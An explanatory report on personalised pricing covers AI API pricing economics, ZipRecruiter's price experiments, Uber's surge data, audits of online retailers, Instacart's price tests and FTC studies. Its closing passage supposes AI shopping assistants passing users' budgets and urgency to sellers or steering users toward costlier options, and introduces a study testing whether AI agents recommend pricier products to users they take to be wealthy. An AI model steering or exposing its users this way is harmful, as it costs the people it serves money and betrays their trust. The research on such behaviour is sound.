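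Marginal cost also varies with demand. Du notes that the cost of running a model falls as the machines get busier, up to the limit of the available hardware. An extra request at three in the morning may cost little more than electricity, but at a busy hour it may displace another customer's request, and its true cost is then whatever that customer would have paid. Du puts the cost of training a model at $1 million to $400 million. The markup rule leaves out this cost because it doesn't change with sales, but the provider still has to recover it.

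Providers also sell several models, so a customer who leaves one may switch to another from the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost one for one with the new model's growth, while use of rivals' models barely changed. If customers who leave an expensive Claude model mostly switch to another Claude model, Anthropic can profitably charge a higher markup than that model's elasticity alone suggests.

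Usage data from the first month after a price rise can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. A company that has built its software around one model needs weeks or months to test a replacement, so its use may barely change at first. Demirer and colleagues stress that their estimates are for the short run and that longer-run responses could be larger. A provider that set its markup from one month's reaction would be basing it on how slowly customers switch, and would see their full response only after they had finished moving.

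### Telling customers apart

Setting a separate price for each customer requires estimating each customer's price elasticity, and one customer's usage is noisy. Suppose a customer's monthly use swings by about 30% for reasons unrelated to price. If the provider cuts the price by 10% and compares use in the months before and after, the estimated elasticity has a standard error of about 4, far too large to distinguish an elasticity of 1.5 from one of 3. Pooling 400 similar customers reduces the standard error to about 0.2.

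The provider therefore has to group customers, and usage data help with this even without price changes. Request sizes, working hours, choice of model and task labels all help it decide which customers are similar. It can then estimate an elasticity for each group, or let *e* in the demand curve depend on these traits.

On OpenRouter, the prices people pay and the models they choose can vary widely by use case. OpenRouter sorts a random sample of requests into use cases, and Demirer and colleagues calculated the average price paid in each per million prompt tokens in late 2025. It was $1.40 for search-engine optimisation (making websites rank higher in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Programmers used the most capable models on average and translators the least capable.

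Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that willingness to pay differs across uses. But the prices people choose to pay give only a lower bound on what they would pay. People paying 16 cents for legal work may have found a cheap model that is good enough, and might still pay ten times as much if it disappeared. A provider that raised prices for marketers and lowered them for lawyers based on these averages could easily end up charging more to the group willing to pay less.

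It also helps a provider to know how much of a customer's work goes to rivals, because a customer who already buys from several providers, which economists call multi-homing, can switch more easily. Demirer and colleagues studied Microsoft Azure's records of which models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. They found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model, which the researchers attributed to experimentation. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so many of these firms were trying several models from one developer. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a preliminary study, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, which is less surprising because OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy.

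A provider could also estimate each customer's tastes directly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and pick the better one. Its statistical model lets the weight on qualities such as accuracy, length and formatting vary by user. Choosing the best of ten models' answers using the prompt alone beat always serving the best single model 54% of the time. Adding knowledge of the user raised this to 65% and accounted for 69% of the total gain in satisfaction. In a simulation, 40 choices by a new user closed 58% of the gap between choosing with and without knowledge of the user.

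Arena's users pay nothing and see no prices, so Fradkin and colleagues can estimate how much more one user cares about accuracy than another, but not what either would pay for it. Converting these preferences into dollars requires knowing how much satisfaction a customer loses for each extra dollar charged. If a more accurate answer adds 0.6 units of satisfaction and each dollar takes away 0.3, the added accuracy is worth $2 to the customer. To estimate the satisfaction lost per dollar, the provider would again have to change prices.

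### Learning from each purchase

A provider with a group estimate can adjust it for each customer by averaging it with the customer's own estimate, weighting each by its precision. Suppose customers in a group have an average elasticity of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between them. After one price change, a customer's own estimate has a standard error of 4 and should get about 1.5% of the weight. After 16 price changes, it should get 20%. Few API customers will go through 16 price changes for the same model, so for most of them the group estimate would always get most of the weight.

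*Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of how quickly a provider could learn what a new customer would pay if the provider could change the price before every request. The provider starts out knowing nothing about the customer, and neither side knows how often the model will succeed at the customer's tasks. A success is worth 1 to the customer, so a request is worth the customer's current estimate of the chance of success. The customer buys when that estimate is at least as high as the price, then privately sees whether the answer was good and updates the estimate. The provider sees only whether the customer bought.

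Whether the customer accepts or refuses each price then tells the provider something about the customer's private experience. Suppose a customer starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which slightly simplifies the paper's assumption. After ten calls, the customer's estimate of the success rate is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67, if seven calls satisfied them, and 0.75 if eight did. If the customer has already shown that the count is at least seven and then refuses a price of 0.75, the provider knows it is exactly seven, without seeing any of the model's answers.

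Du and colleagues propose a method that alternates between two phases. In the calibration phase, the provider raises the price one step at a time until the customer refuses. In the tracking phase, it charges slightly less than it predicts the customer would accept. The tracking phase lengthens with experience, and after 1,000 calls it lasts about 100. When serving is cheap, the provider's loss relative to a seller who could see everything grows with the cube root of the number of periods. When serving costs more, the provider also has to find out whether the customer is worth keeping, and the loss grows with the square root. In one simulation of about 33 million periods with low costs, a seller who knew everything would have earned about 15 million units of profit. The method fell short of that by roughly 4,070 units, and the best standard alternative by 240,000.

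That is close to first-degree price discrimination, achieved from purchase records alone. It works because the simulated customer is consistent and never thinks ahead. A real customer who noticed that accepting a price led to a higher one would start refusing, to look poorer. Du and colleagues leave this case open, along with customers who sometimes buy or refuse at random. An API also normally has one published price for every request, and companies' software would have no way to haggle over each call. A provider could do something closer to the calibration phase at contract renewals, but with one observation a year.

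In another respect, the model understates what a provider could know, because it assumes that the customer's results are private. In practice, a provider processing readable content may see the customer ask again, correct the answer or paste in an error message. For a later Economic Index report on what it calls economic primitives, Anthropic (2026) had Claude label anonymised transcripts by task complexity, whether Claude succeeded, and similar features. The results were published as economic research, and the report contains no sign that Anthropic uses such labels in pricing.

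### What else could do the job

A customer's willingness to pay also depends on what it would do without the provider. Suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour would need six minutes to draft one of the start-up's claim decisions. Each request is then worth about $3 to the start-up, which currently pays 2.2 cents. But if a rival's model does the job equally well for 2 cents, the most the start-up would pay is that price plus the cost of switching. If testing and rewriting the prompts costs $20,000, spread over the 5 million requests it sends in a year, switching adds 0.4 cents per request and the maximum is 2.4 cents. An estimate based only on the clerk's wages would be 125 times too high.

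Customers' tasks are getting easier to recognise. According to Anthropic, the ten most common tasks made up 32% of API records in November 2025, up from 28% in August, and fixing software errors accounted for one in ten records. A provider could cover much of its traffic by estimating the value of a few dozen tasks. Working out a customer's alternatives is harder, because the provider rarely sees the other quotes the customer has received or the freelancers the customer has stopped hiring.

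In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied companies' spending through the financial technology firm Ramp. Among the firms most exposed to AI, each dollar less spent on online labour went with about three cents more spent on AI. If the AI did the same work, those firms kept nearly all of the saving and might be willing to pay far more for the AI, up to the cost of the labour it replaced. The comparison doesn't establish that the AI did the same work, since a firm may also spend less on freelancers because it has less work to do. Even if the AI did, competition would keep its price far below the cost of that labour for any task that several models can do.

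On OpenRouter, customers of closed models appear to switch mostly to other closed models. Lisk estimates that when a closed model gets more expensive, use of another closed model rises about 15 times as strongly, on average, as use of an open-weight one. The most a customer of a leading closed model would pay would then depend mainly on the price of the next-best closed model, even though open-weight models are far cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that the most used model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months, so an estimate of that limit based on what rivals offered in spring may be wrong by autumn.

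## How much does a seller gain by pricing customers individually?

In the autumn of 2015, the job site ZipRecruiter used a statistical model to set a separate price for each of several thousand small employers. It earned 84% more per prospective customer than at its usual price. In the same test, a single higher price for everyone produced about four fifths of that gain. An AI provider can find a better single price by testing prices, so it needs data on individual customers' usage only for the rest of the gain.

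ZipRecruiter is unusual because it actually charged the personal prices. Most estimates of what individual data is worth to a seller come from simulations.

### Purchase histories and browsing records

Grocery shops recorded what individual households bought long before websites did. *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby, 1996) used such records to work out which households should get a discount coupon and how large it should be. When a household's history was short, the model relied more on the pattern across all households.

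In one study's calculations, even a rather short purchase history made targeted coupons worth 2.5 times as much to the seller as sending everyone the same coupon. Targeting based on a single observed purchase was worth 50% more than the blanket coupon, and demographic information added little. These figures only compare coupon schemes, so if the blanket coupon earns very little, 2.5 times as much may still be a small part of profit.

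Customers can distort their purchase histories by holding out for lower prices, as Shiller points out in *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (2016). Web browsing is harder to manipulate, because shoppers don't know which sites identify them as keen buyers. Shiller estimated what Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, could have earned in 2006 by using browsing data to set prices.

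The data came from ComScore, which tracks the browsing of a large panel of computer users, and covered the demographics of 61,312 users and their visits to 4,788 websites. Shiller had to infer whether most users subscribed to Netflix, and counted those who averaged more than two Netflix pages per visit as subscribers. Shiller then used a machine-learning model to predict each user's chance of subscribing, and corrected its precision using 5,000 users held back from the training data. Frequent visitors to Amazon, Wikipedia and film review sites were more likely to subscribe.

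Netflix's prices had not changed, so Shiller had to assume that its markup was already the most profitable one. In the simplest version of this approach, the markup then gives the elasticity of demand. Netflix's variable costs were 62.9% of its revenue, so its prices were about 1.59 times marginal cost. That markup maximizes profit only if the elasticity is about 2.7.

In the simulation, personal prices based on demographics raise Netflix's profit by 0.30%, and prices based on both demographics and browsing raise it by 14.55%. In the published version (Shiller 2020), the gains are 0.25% and 12.99%.

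The browsing figure looks large partly because Netflix's total profit was small. In the 2016 version's accounts, the company had revenue of $997 million, variable costs of $627 million and fixed costs of $305 million, which left about $65 million. A 14.55% increase in profit is therefore about $9.5 million, which is 1% of revenue or 2.6% of profit before fixed costs. Netflix could also have raised total profit by 8.87% without personal data by choosing better relative prices for its one-, two- and three-disc plans.

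With individual pricing, the median user would have paid about 4% less than Netflix actually charged. The top 1% of users would have paid at least 17% more, and the user predicted to value Netflix most would have paid 64% more.

### What businesses would pay for an online service

ZipRecruiter is a closer match for an AI provider, since it sells an online service to businesses. Employers pay a monthly subscription to post jobs and receive suitable CVs. In 2015 small employers, typically with fewer than 50 staff and one to three jobs to fill, paid $99 a month. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports two experiments on new customers of this kind.

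In ZipRecruiter's first experiment, 7,867 employers who reached the payment page each saw one of ten randomly assigned prices between $19 and $399. Of those shown $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. Quadrupling the price from $99 to $399 lost the company a little over half its new customers.

Dubé and Misra estimate that the elasticity of demand at ZipRecruiter's price of $99 was only 0.33. Serving another employer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, and when marginal cost is zero, the most profitable price is the one at which elasticity equals one. They estimate that price at $327, more than three times what ZipRecruiter was charging. Shiller's shortcut of assuming that the current price is already the most profitable would have given an elasticity of one, three times their estimate.

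The best single price fell to $261 once the estimate allowed for customers who stay, because a higher price loses future months of subscription as well as the first. This matters for AI providers too, because most of their revenue comes from customers who keep buying.

To set personal prices, Dubé and Misra used what employers had told ZipRecruiter while registering, such as their state, the type of job, and whether it came with medical insurance. Twelve such answers became 133 yes-or-no variables. In their model, the chance that an employer subscribes at price *p* is

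Pr(subscribe) = 1 / (1 + exp(*bp* − *a*)),

where *a* reflects how much the employer wants the service and *b* how sensitive it is to price. Both depend on the employer's answers.

A seller needs to know both *a* and *b*. Suppose one employer has *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.006, and another has *a* = −0.7 and *b* = 0.004. Each has a 25% chance of subscribing at $99, but expected revenue is highest at a price of about $198 for the first and $289 for the second.

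With 266 possible effects and fewer than 8,000 employers, an ordinary regression would have fitted many chance patterns. Dubé and Misra therefore used LASSO, a method that penalises every coefficient and sets the weak ones to zero. They ran it 100 times with different random weights on the employers each time, then chose the price for each employer that gave the highest expected revenue, averaged over the 100 sets of estimates.

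The resulting prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. About a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so those prices depend on the assumed shape of the demand curve. ZipRecruiter's managers were unlikely to consider charging more than $499, partly because they feared losing customers' goodwill, so Dubé and Misra also calculated prices capped at $499.

### How much came from the better single price

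In the second experiment, in October and November 2015, ZipRecruiter randomly assigned each new employer the old price of $99, a single price of $249, or a capped personal price. The company chose $249 over $327 because others in the industry charged similar amounts and the predicted loss of profit was small.

| Revenue per prospective customer | Old price ($99) | Single higher price | Personal prices | Share of the total gain from the single price |
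|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, no cap | $25.09 | $39.01 (at $327) | $46.57 | 65% |
| Predicted, $499 cap | $25.09 | $39.01 (at $327) | $42.21 | 81% |
| Actually charged, $499 cap | $22.57 | $37.79 (at $249) | $41.59 | 80% |

The last column divides the gain from the single price by the gain from personal prices, both measured against $99.

Personal prices earned $3.80 (10%) more per prospect than the $249 price. This gain is less certain than the gain from raising the price for everyone. Its p-value is 0.069, and Dubé and Misra estimate an 87% probability that personal prices were more profitable. Using data from the first experiment, their model predicted revenue of $41.05 per prospect under personal prices, close to the $41.59 that ZipRecruiter received.

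For a seller that already has a good single price, 8% to 10% is a better guide to the gain from personalising than the uncapped prediction of 19% over the best single price. The uncapped prediction relies on prices above $499, which ZipRecruiter never charged.

ZipRecruiter's marginal cost was close to zero, so its 10% rise in revenue also raised profit before fixed costs by about 10%, still much more than the 2.6% simulated for Netflix. Employers seem to differ a great deal in how much they value recruitment. Dubé and Misra estimated each employer's consumer surplus from having the service available at $99, and the estimates for the middle 95% of employers ranged from about $24 to $444.

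About a month after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its base price to $249 and kept that price until at least May 2021. It later added a menu of plans.

### Who paid less

Under the uncapped personal prices, 63% of employers would have paid less than the best single price of $327. In the second experiment, nearly 70% of the employers with personal prices were offered less than $327.

Personal pricing looks less favourable to customers when compared with any price that ZipRecruiter actually charged. No employer in the second experiment got a price below the old $99. In the first experiment's sample, the median personal price was $277, so more than half of those employers would have paid more than the $249 that ZipRecruiter later charged everyone. Whether most customers benefit from personal pricing therefore depends on what the seller would otherwise have charged, and a provider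 that presents a personal price as a discount can choose the comparison that suits it.

Surplus also depends heavily on the cap. The figures below are model predictions per prospective customer, and total surplus is the sum of the other two columns.

| Prices | ZipRecruiter's revenue | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | $39.01 | $95.22 | $134.23 |
| Personal, no cap | $46.57 | $71.41 | $117.98 |
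| Personal, $499 cap | $42.21 | $93.28 | $135.49 |

Without a cap, employers lose 25% of their surplus, which is more than ZipRecruiter gains, so total surplus falls by 12%. About as many employers subscribe as at $327, but the high prices drive away some of the employers who value the service most. With the cap, employers lose only 2% and total surplus rises slightly. Compared with the $249 price, however, even capped personal prices cost the average employer $12, or 11% of their surplus. ZipRecruiter gained about $4 per prospect from the same change in the second experiment.

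The employers that gained were mostly small companies and those hiring part-time staff. Employers offering full-time jobs with generous benefits tended to pay more. Dubé and Misra also tried 62 combinations of the registration data to see what would happen if a law barred ZipRecruiter from using some of it. Every combination left employers as a group worse off than a single price of $327, but using less data did not always help them. Prices based only on job benefits left them almost $1 worse off, on average, than prices that also used the type of company and the number of openings.

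### What a platform can learn from its own logs

Unlike ZipRecruiter, which had no usage history for its new customers, Uber had detailed records of its riders. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016), written by a team that included two Uber employees, used those records to estimate a demand curve without running an experiment. It covered about 48 million occasions in the first 24 weeks of 2015 when someone in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York or San Francisco opened the app to look for an UberX ride. Uber's logs recorded the price each person saw and whether they requested a car, so the data included the offers people turned down.

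When there are too few drivers, Uber multiplies its normal fare by a surge factor. Its software used to calculate this factor to many decimal places but charge riders a rounded one. A rider whose factor came out at 1.249 paid 1.2 times the normal fare, while a rider at 1.251 paid 1.3 times. Conditions for the two were almost identical, so any sudden difference in requests should come from the price. At that threshold, the price rose by 8.3% and requests fell by about 3%, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.36.

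Waiting times also fell by about eight seconds at the thresholds, mainly because fewer people were requesting cars. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this because shorter waits make riders seem less sensitive to price than they are. They estimated an elasticity of 0.55 across all the thresholds.

Price elasticity varied less between groups than one might expect. It was 0.33 in Los Angeles and higher in the other three cities. By time of the week, it ranged from 0.46 outside rush hour on weekdays to 0.66 during the day on weekends. Frequent riders were the most sensitive to price, so a seller's heaviest users are not necessarily its most captive.

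Riders received an estimated $1.57 of surplus for each dollar they spent at the normal fare. In 2015, the total for the four cities was about $2.9 billion, more than six times what Uber earned from UberX there. Even with perfect knowledge of its riders, Uber could not have collected nearly that much, because the estimate comes from brief price rises, when riders had little time to arrange an alternative. Cohen and colleagues compare the surplus to the harm riders would suffer if Uber's system failed for a day.

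Unlike Uber's logs, an AI provider's API logs don't show the requests a customer considered but decided were too expensive. The closest equivalent to a rider closing the app is a company rejecting a quote, which would appear in the sales team's records. A provider that rounds its discounts could use those records to copy the Uber method. If its formula gives one customer a 12.4% discount and another 12.6%, and it rounds these to 10% and 15%, it can compare how often customers just below and just above 12.5% sign. But it would need many quotes near that cutoff, and even the largest provider negotiates far fewer contracts than Uber has riders.

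Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarises later research on ride-hailing prices based on how much each rider has shown they will pay for a shorter wait. In simulations, riders lose on average while total surplus rises. But the platform can capture much of the extra profit without any data about the rider, by charging more for rides that arrive sooner. AI providers already do something similar with fast modes and batch discounts, so they may already earn some of the profit that personal data could bring them.

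### How far this is from first-degree price discrimination

Dubé and Misra calculated what ZipRecruiter would earn if it knew exactly how much every employer was willing to pay. Uncapped personal prices based on all the answers employers gave would earn only 30% of that amount, which works out to about $155 per prospect. Switching to these prices from a single price of $327 would raise revenue per prospect from $39 to just under $47, closing between 6% and 7% of the gap between $39 and $155.

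Most of the gap comes from differences between customers that the registration data cannot explain. Two employers in the same state, hiring for the same job with the same benefits, get the same price even if one urgently needs to fill the post and the other is only browsing. More data would help, but only up to a point. Dubé and Misra note that researchers who follow a household's grocery shopping over time still see a lot of brand switching they cannot predict.

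A provider renewing a contract would know much more about its customer than ZipRecruiter knew about a new employer. It would know the customer's past usage and how that usage changed when prices did. The coupon research suggests that such histories are worth more than general descriptions of the customer.

ZipRecruiter's customers were easier to price individually than a large AI customer would be. They saw their price only after registering, so they could not easily compare it with anyone else's, and lying about the job would have brought them unsuitable CVs. Dubé and Misra also did not expect rivals to react, because every price they recommended was above the old one. A company that spends millions on tokens can ask several providers for quotes and move some of its traffic elsewhere before the renewal to look ready to leave.

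## Do online platforms set personal prices?

ZipRecruiter charged personal prices in a 2015 experiment. It is much less clear whether large online platforms do so routinely. Auditors have repeatedly found that people see different prices for the same product at the same time, but they have seldom traced the difference to data about the individual.

### Four practices that look alike

A shopper who discovers that someone else paid less usually can't tell why. There are at least four possible reasons.

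| Practice | What decides the price | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price that changes over time | Supply, demand and timing | An air fare that rises as the plane fills |
| Random price test | Chance | Some ZipRecruiter customers saw $99 and others $399 |
| Group price or coupon | A shared trait, such as location or membership | A hotel discount for anyone with an account |
| Personal price | Data about the individual customer | ZipRecruiter's prices based on each employer's answers |

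People can disagree about whether prices are personalised. In an early case, Amazon's customers noticed that DVD prices fell when they deleted their cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) describes Amazon as having briefly tested personalised prices for frequent shoppers. According to Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Amazon said it had tested different prices but had not based them on customers' demographic profiles, and it refunded the people affected.

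Group prices can also have effects the seller did not intend. The office supplier Staples charged less to website visitors who had a competing shop within 20 miles. It needed to know only their location, which it estimated from their internet address. On average, people on lower incomes paid more, because fewer of them lived near a competitor.

In a random price test, chance alone decides who pays more, so the test is not personal pricing. But a seller can use the results to start setting individual prices, as ZipRecruiter did.

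### How an audit works

The obvious way to look for personal prices is to have two people search for the same product at the same time. This produces many false alarms because stock changes from minute to minute, regional taxes differ, and a website's data centres may give different prices.

To distinguish personalized pricing from background noise, Hannak and colleagues included a duplicate in every comparison. To test whether a site treats Safari users differently from Firefox users, for example, they would send three searches at once, one from Safari and two from identical copies of Firefox. If the two Firefox searches disagreed on 2% of prices, that would be the site's background noise. If Safari and Firefox disagreed on 8%, the browser would probably account for most of the difference.

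Tests on Expedia show why an audit needs identical twin accounts. The twins' search results never matched each other, although each twin's results consistently matched those of some other, apparently unrelated account. Expedia was using cookies to sort visitors into groups at random and showing each group a different list of hotels. A test account that cleared its cookies after every search landed in the three groups 62%, 21% and 9% of the time. At those rates, two identical visitors would see different lists more than half the time. An auditor who compared one Safari user with one Firefox user could easily have blamed the browser for the difference.

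Even a careful audit can miss personal pricing. Fake accounts let researchers change one trait at a time, but a seller that relies on years of purchases or on data bought from brokers has no such data on a new account. Real customers have these histories, but they differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell which trait affected the price. Sellers can also hide personal prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a shop that advertises one price to everybody and emails each customer a different coupon.

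All of these methods need a price that many people can look up at once, so they would not work on AI providers' private discounts.

### What the audits found

Hannak and colleagues studied 16 American shopping and travel sites in spring 2014. They first recruited 300 people, 100 each for general shops, hotels and rental cars, who ran a set list of searches from their own browsers. The researchers' server forwarded each search to the site and, at the same moment, sent two copies of it without cookies.

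On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. Home Depot, Sears and several travel sites had more, and they showed real users higher prices, on average, than they showed the cookie-free copies. One site quoted a user $633 for a hotel room and quoted both copies $565. The researchers found personalised prices or personalised ordering of results on nine sites, but could not identify the user traits behind it. Expedia told them it did not charge different customers different prices for rental cars, and could not explain why the researchers' data suggested otherwise.

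The researchers then used fake accounts to test whether prices varied with a user's browser, operating system, login status, or past clicks and purchases. The price differences they could explain were modest and applied to whole groups of users. Cheaptickets and its sister site Orbitz offered logged-in members about $12 off roughly 5% of hotels. Travelocity took about $15 off a similar share for people using Apple's mobile browser. Home Depot charged Android users an average of 41 cents more on about 6% of products, possibly because its mobile site ran on different code.

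The test closest to personal pricing used purchase histories. Every night for a week, the researchers logged in to accounts on travel sites and clicked on or reserved the cheapest option with some accounts and the most expensive with others. Hotel rooms averaged $108 a night for the low-price accounts and $329 for the high-price accounts. Priceline afterwards showed the low-price accounts its hotels in a different order, but the researchers found no site that changed its prices because of this history. A week may be too short for a site to draw conclusions about a customer, so this result is weak evidence about accounts with years of purchases.

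Several sites changed what shoppers saw first without changing any price, a practice known as price steering. Expedia divided users into groups at random and showed some groups more expensive hotels at the top of the list. Home Depot showed more expensive products to people on phones.

Other audits also found more evidence of location pricing and steering than of personal prices. In an earlier study, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013), Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues collected prices from 340 volunteers through a browser extension to find the shops whose prices varied most. According to Hannak and colleagues, this variation depended mostly on the shopper's location. The 2013 study did not use twin accounts, so noise is harder to rule out.

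The European Commission's 2018 mystery-shopping study covered 160 websites selling televisions, shoes, hotel rooms or air tickets in eight countries. About three fifths of the sites ranked offers differently based on information about the shopper. Prices for identical products differed in only about 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was under 2%.

### Airlines and ride-hailing

Hannak and colleagues cite a study by Vissers and others that found no price discrimination on the websites of 25 major airlines, despite the industry's reputation for raising fares when a customer searches twice. That study is now more than a decade old, and airlines have since bought more sophisticated pricing software. In 2025 Delta told investors that it planned to use AI to help set a fifth of its domestic fares by the end of the year. After several senators objected, the company said it did not use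 personal data to set individual fares. Both statements can be true, because software can forecast demand for a flight without using data about the individual passenger.

Ride-hailing fares are even harder to audit because they vary with location and time. Pandey and Caliskan (2021) analysed more than 100 million trips in Chicago and found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents and more poverty. The public records they used contain no information about individual riders, so they cannot show whether two people requesting the same ride got different quotes. The higher fares might also reflect a shortage of drivers in some areas. In a policy statement it proposed in 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats fares that vary with a neighbourhood's supply and demand as ordinary price changes.

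The House of Representatives' oversight committee wrote to Uber, Lyft, Expedia, Booking and Instacart about personal pricing in March 2026. In a later letter, it noted that several of the companies it had contacted own patents on technology for tracking consumers' behaviour (House Oversight Committee, 2026). Companies patent many things they never use, so the patents are evidence that these companies are interested in the technology, but not that they use it.

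### The Instacart price tests

The best-documented recent case involves Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' shops. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) reports five tests run in September 2025 by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer group Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union at three Safeway and two Target stores. In each test, they asked volunteers to fill identical baskets from the same shop at the same time and send in screenshots. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in usable data.

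Almost three quarters of the products appeared at more than one price. Where prices differed, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13% and reached 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied less, by about 7%, partly because some shoppers with expensive baskets got the lowest price on particular items.

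At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all shoppers fell into one of seven groups whose members all saw the same price for each item. This pattern could suggest profiling, but software that assigned each account to a test group at random would also produce it.

The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart predicted what a shopper paid, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences. Instacart told them it assigned customers to tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The results are consistent with that account but don't prove it. If basket prices vary between shoppers with a standard deviation of 2.5%, comparing two halves of a sample of 193 would usually detect a difference of about 1% but could easily miss one of 0.5%. The researchers also had no shopping histories for participants in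 the Safeway tests.

Instacart said that food brands advertising on its platform may use individual customers' behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotions. Instacart's software could also target offers by whether a customer was new or how close they were to a competing shop. Any personal pricing on Instacart is more likely to occur through coupons than shelf prices.

Some shoppers also saw different discounts on products that cost everyone the same. A bottle of ketchup was $4.99 for all of them at one Safeway, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Instacart may have been testing how large a discount has to look before people buy.

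Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of the roughly $17,400 such a family spends on groceries, so it compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart reassigned shoppers at random for each test, few families would get the most expensive basket every time.

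Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In its announcement, Instacart promised that two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and targeted promotions continue. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson later told a Senate hearing that the agency's investigation of Instacart had led the company to cancel the project, according to WHIO-TV (2026).

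### The Federal Trade Commission's study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC demand documents from companies for a general study without accusing anyone of an offence. In July 2024, the FTC used this power to order eight companies that supply pricing technology or advice to explain how their products use consumer data. Outsiders rarely see such documents, so the study could have answered many questions that audits cannot.

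FTC staff published their first findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. In its announcement, the FTC said retailers could use a person's location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements to tailor prices. The six companies had at least 250 clients between them, from grocery shops to clothing retailers.

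This is good evidence that the tools exist, but weak evidence of how sellers use them. The announcement does not report how many of the companies' 250 clients set personal prices. Confidentiality rules limited FTC staff to hypothetical examples. In one, a website identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. This is steering, because the customer is not charged more for the same thermometer. In a blog post about the findings, FTC staff described surveillance pricing as "relatively nascent".

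The commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings, with Ferguson, then a commissioner, voting against. In a same-day dissent, he accused the outgoing majority of rushing out summaries of a couple of months' worth of documents to get a press release before the change of president (Ferguson, 2025). Days later he became chairman and closed the public consultation the agency had just opened (Retail Brew, *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing*, 2025). By the end of 2025, Groundwork Collaborative considered the study shelved.

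In August 2026, under the same chairman, the FTC proposed a policy on when undisclosed personal pricing breaks the law. It took comments until September 25 and opened a new study on October 28. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists the nine companies that received orders, none of which is an AI provider: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target.

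These nine companies should be able to answer what the 2024 recipients could not. A company that sells pricing software knows what the software can do, but a retailer knows which features it switched on and what customers then paid. The FTC has asked for the inputs, tools and procedures behind prices and gig workers' pay, which may depend on how readily a driver accepted earlier offers. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to reply (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*), so the first answers are due around the middle of December 2026.

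### What a shopping assistant can learn

Online shops mostly have to guess from clicks what a customer might pay, whereas people often tell an AI assistant outright. Suppose someone writes that their boiler failed last night, that they have a newborn at home, and that a local firm has quoted $4,800 to replace the boiler on Thursday. That message shows that the person has to buy, how soon, and what the best alternative costs. A firm that could do the job tomorrow might get $5,000. ZipRecruiter's registration form did not show how urgently a customer needed to buy.

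An assistant that remembers earlier conversations or can read the user's email may also have information about their income, debts and reactions to past prices. People sometimes misstate their budgets, but a purchase made through the assistant would show how accurate those statements are.

This information can affect what the user pays only if someone uses it to set prices or to decide which options the user sees. If the assistant passed the $4,800 quote to a seller, the seller could set a personal price just above it. If the operator kept the quote to itself, its assistant could still steer the user by recommending the more expensive boilers first. An operator that sells advertising could charge installers more to reach people who need a boiler this week, and installers might eventually pass that cost on to all their customers.

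Operators have made more commitments about advertising than about prices. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that they would not influence answers and that it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers. It does use the topic of a conversation to choose advertisements. Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in December 2025, excluding sensitive subjects such as health and religion. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

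When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said the fee it collected from merchants did not change what users paid. Google faced criticism in January 2026 over a pilot that lets merchants make special offers to people shopping with its AI search. It replied that merchants could use these offers only to lower a price, and that it forbids them to show higher prices on Google than on their own sites. Such a rule stops merchants from charging more than the public price, but they can still set a high public price and give discounts only to people who seem unlikely to pay it, which has the same effect as personal pricing.

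### Assistants that steer by wealth

An AI assistant can cost its user money even when no seller or advertiser is involved. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family to test whether AI agents recommend more expensive products to users they take to be wealthy.

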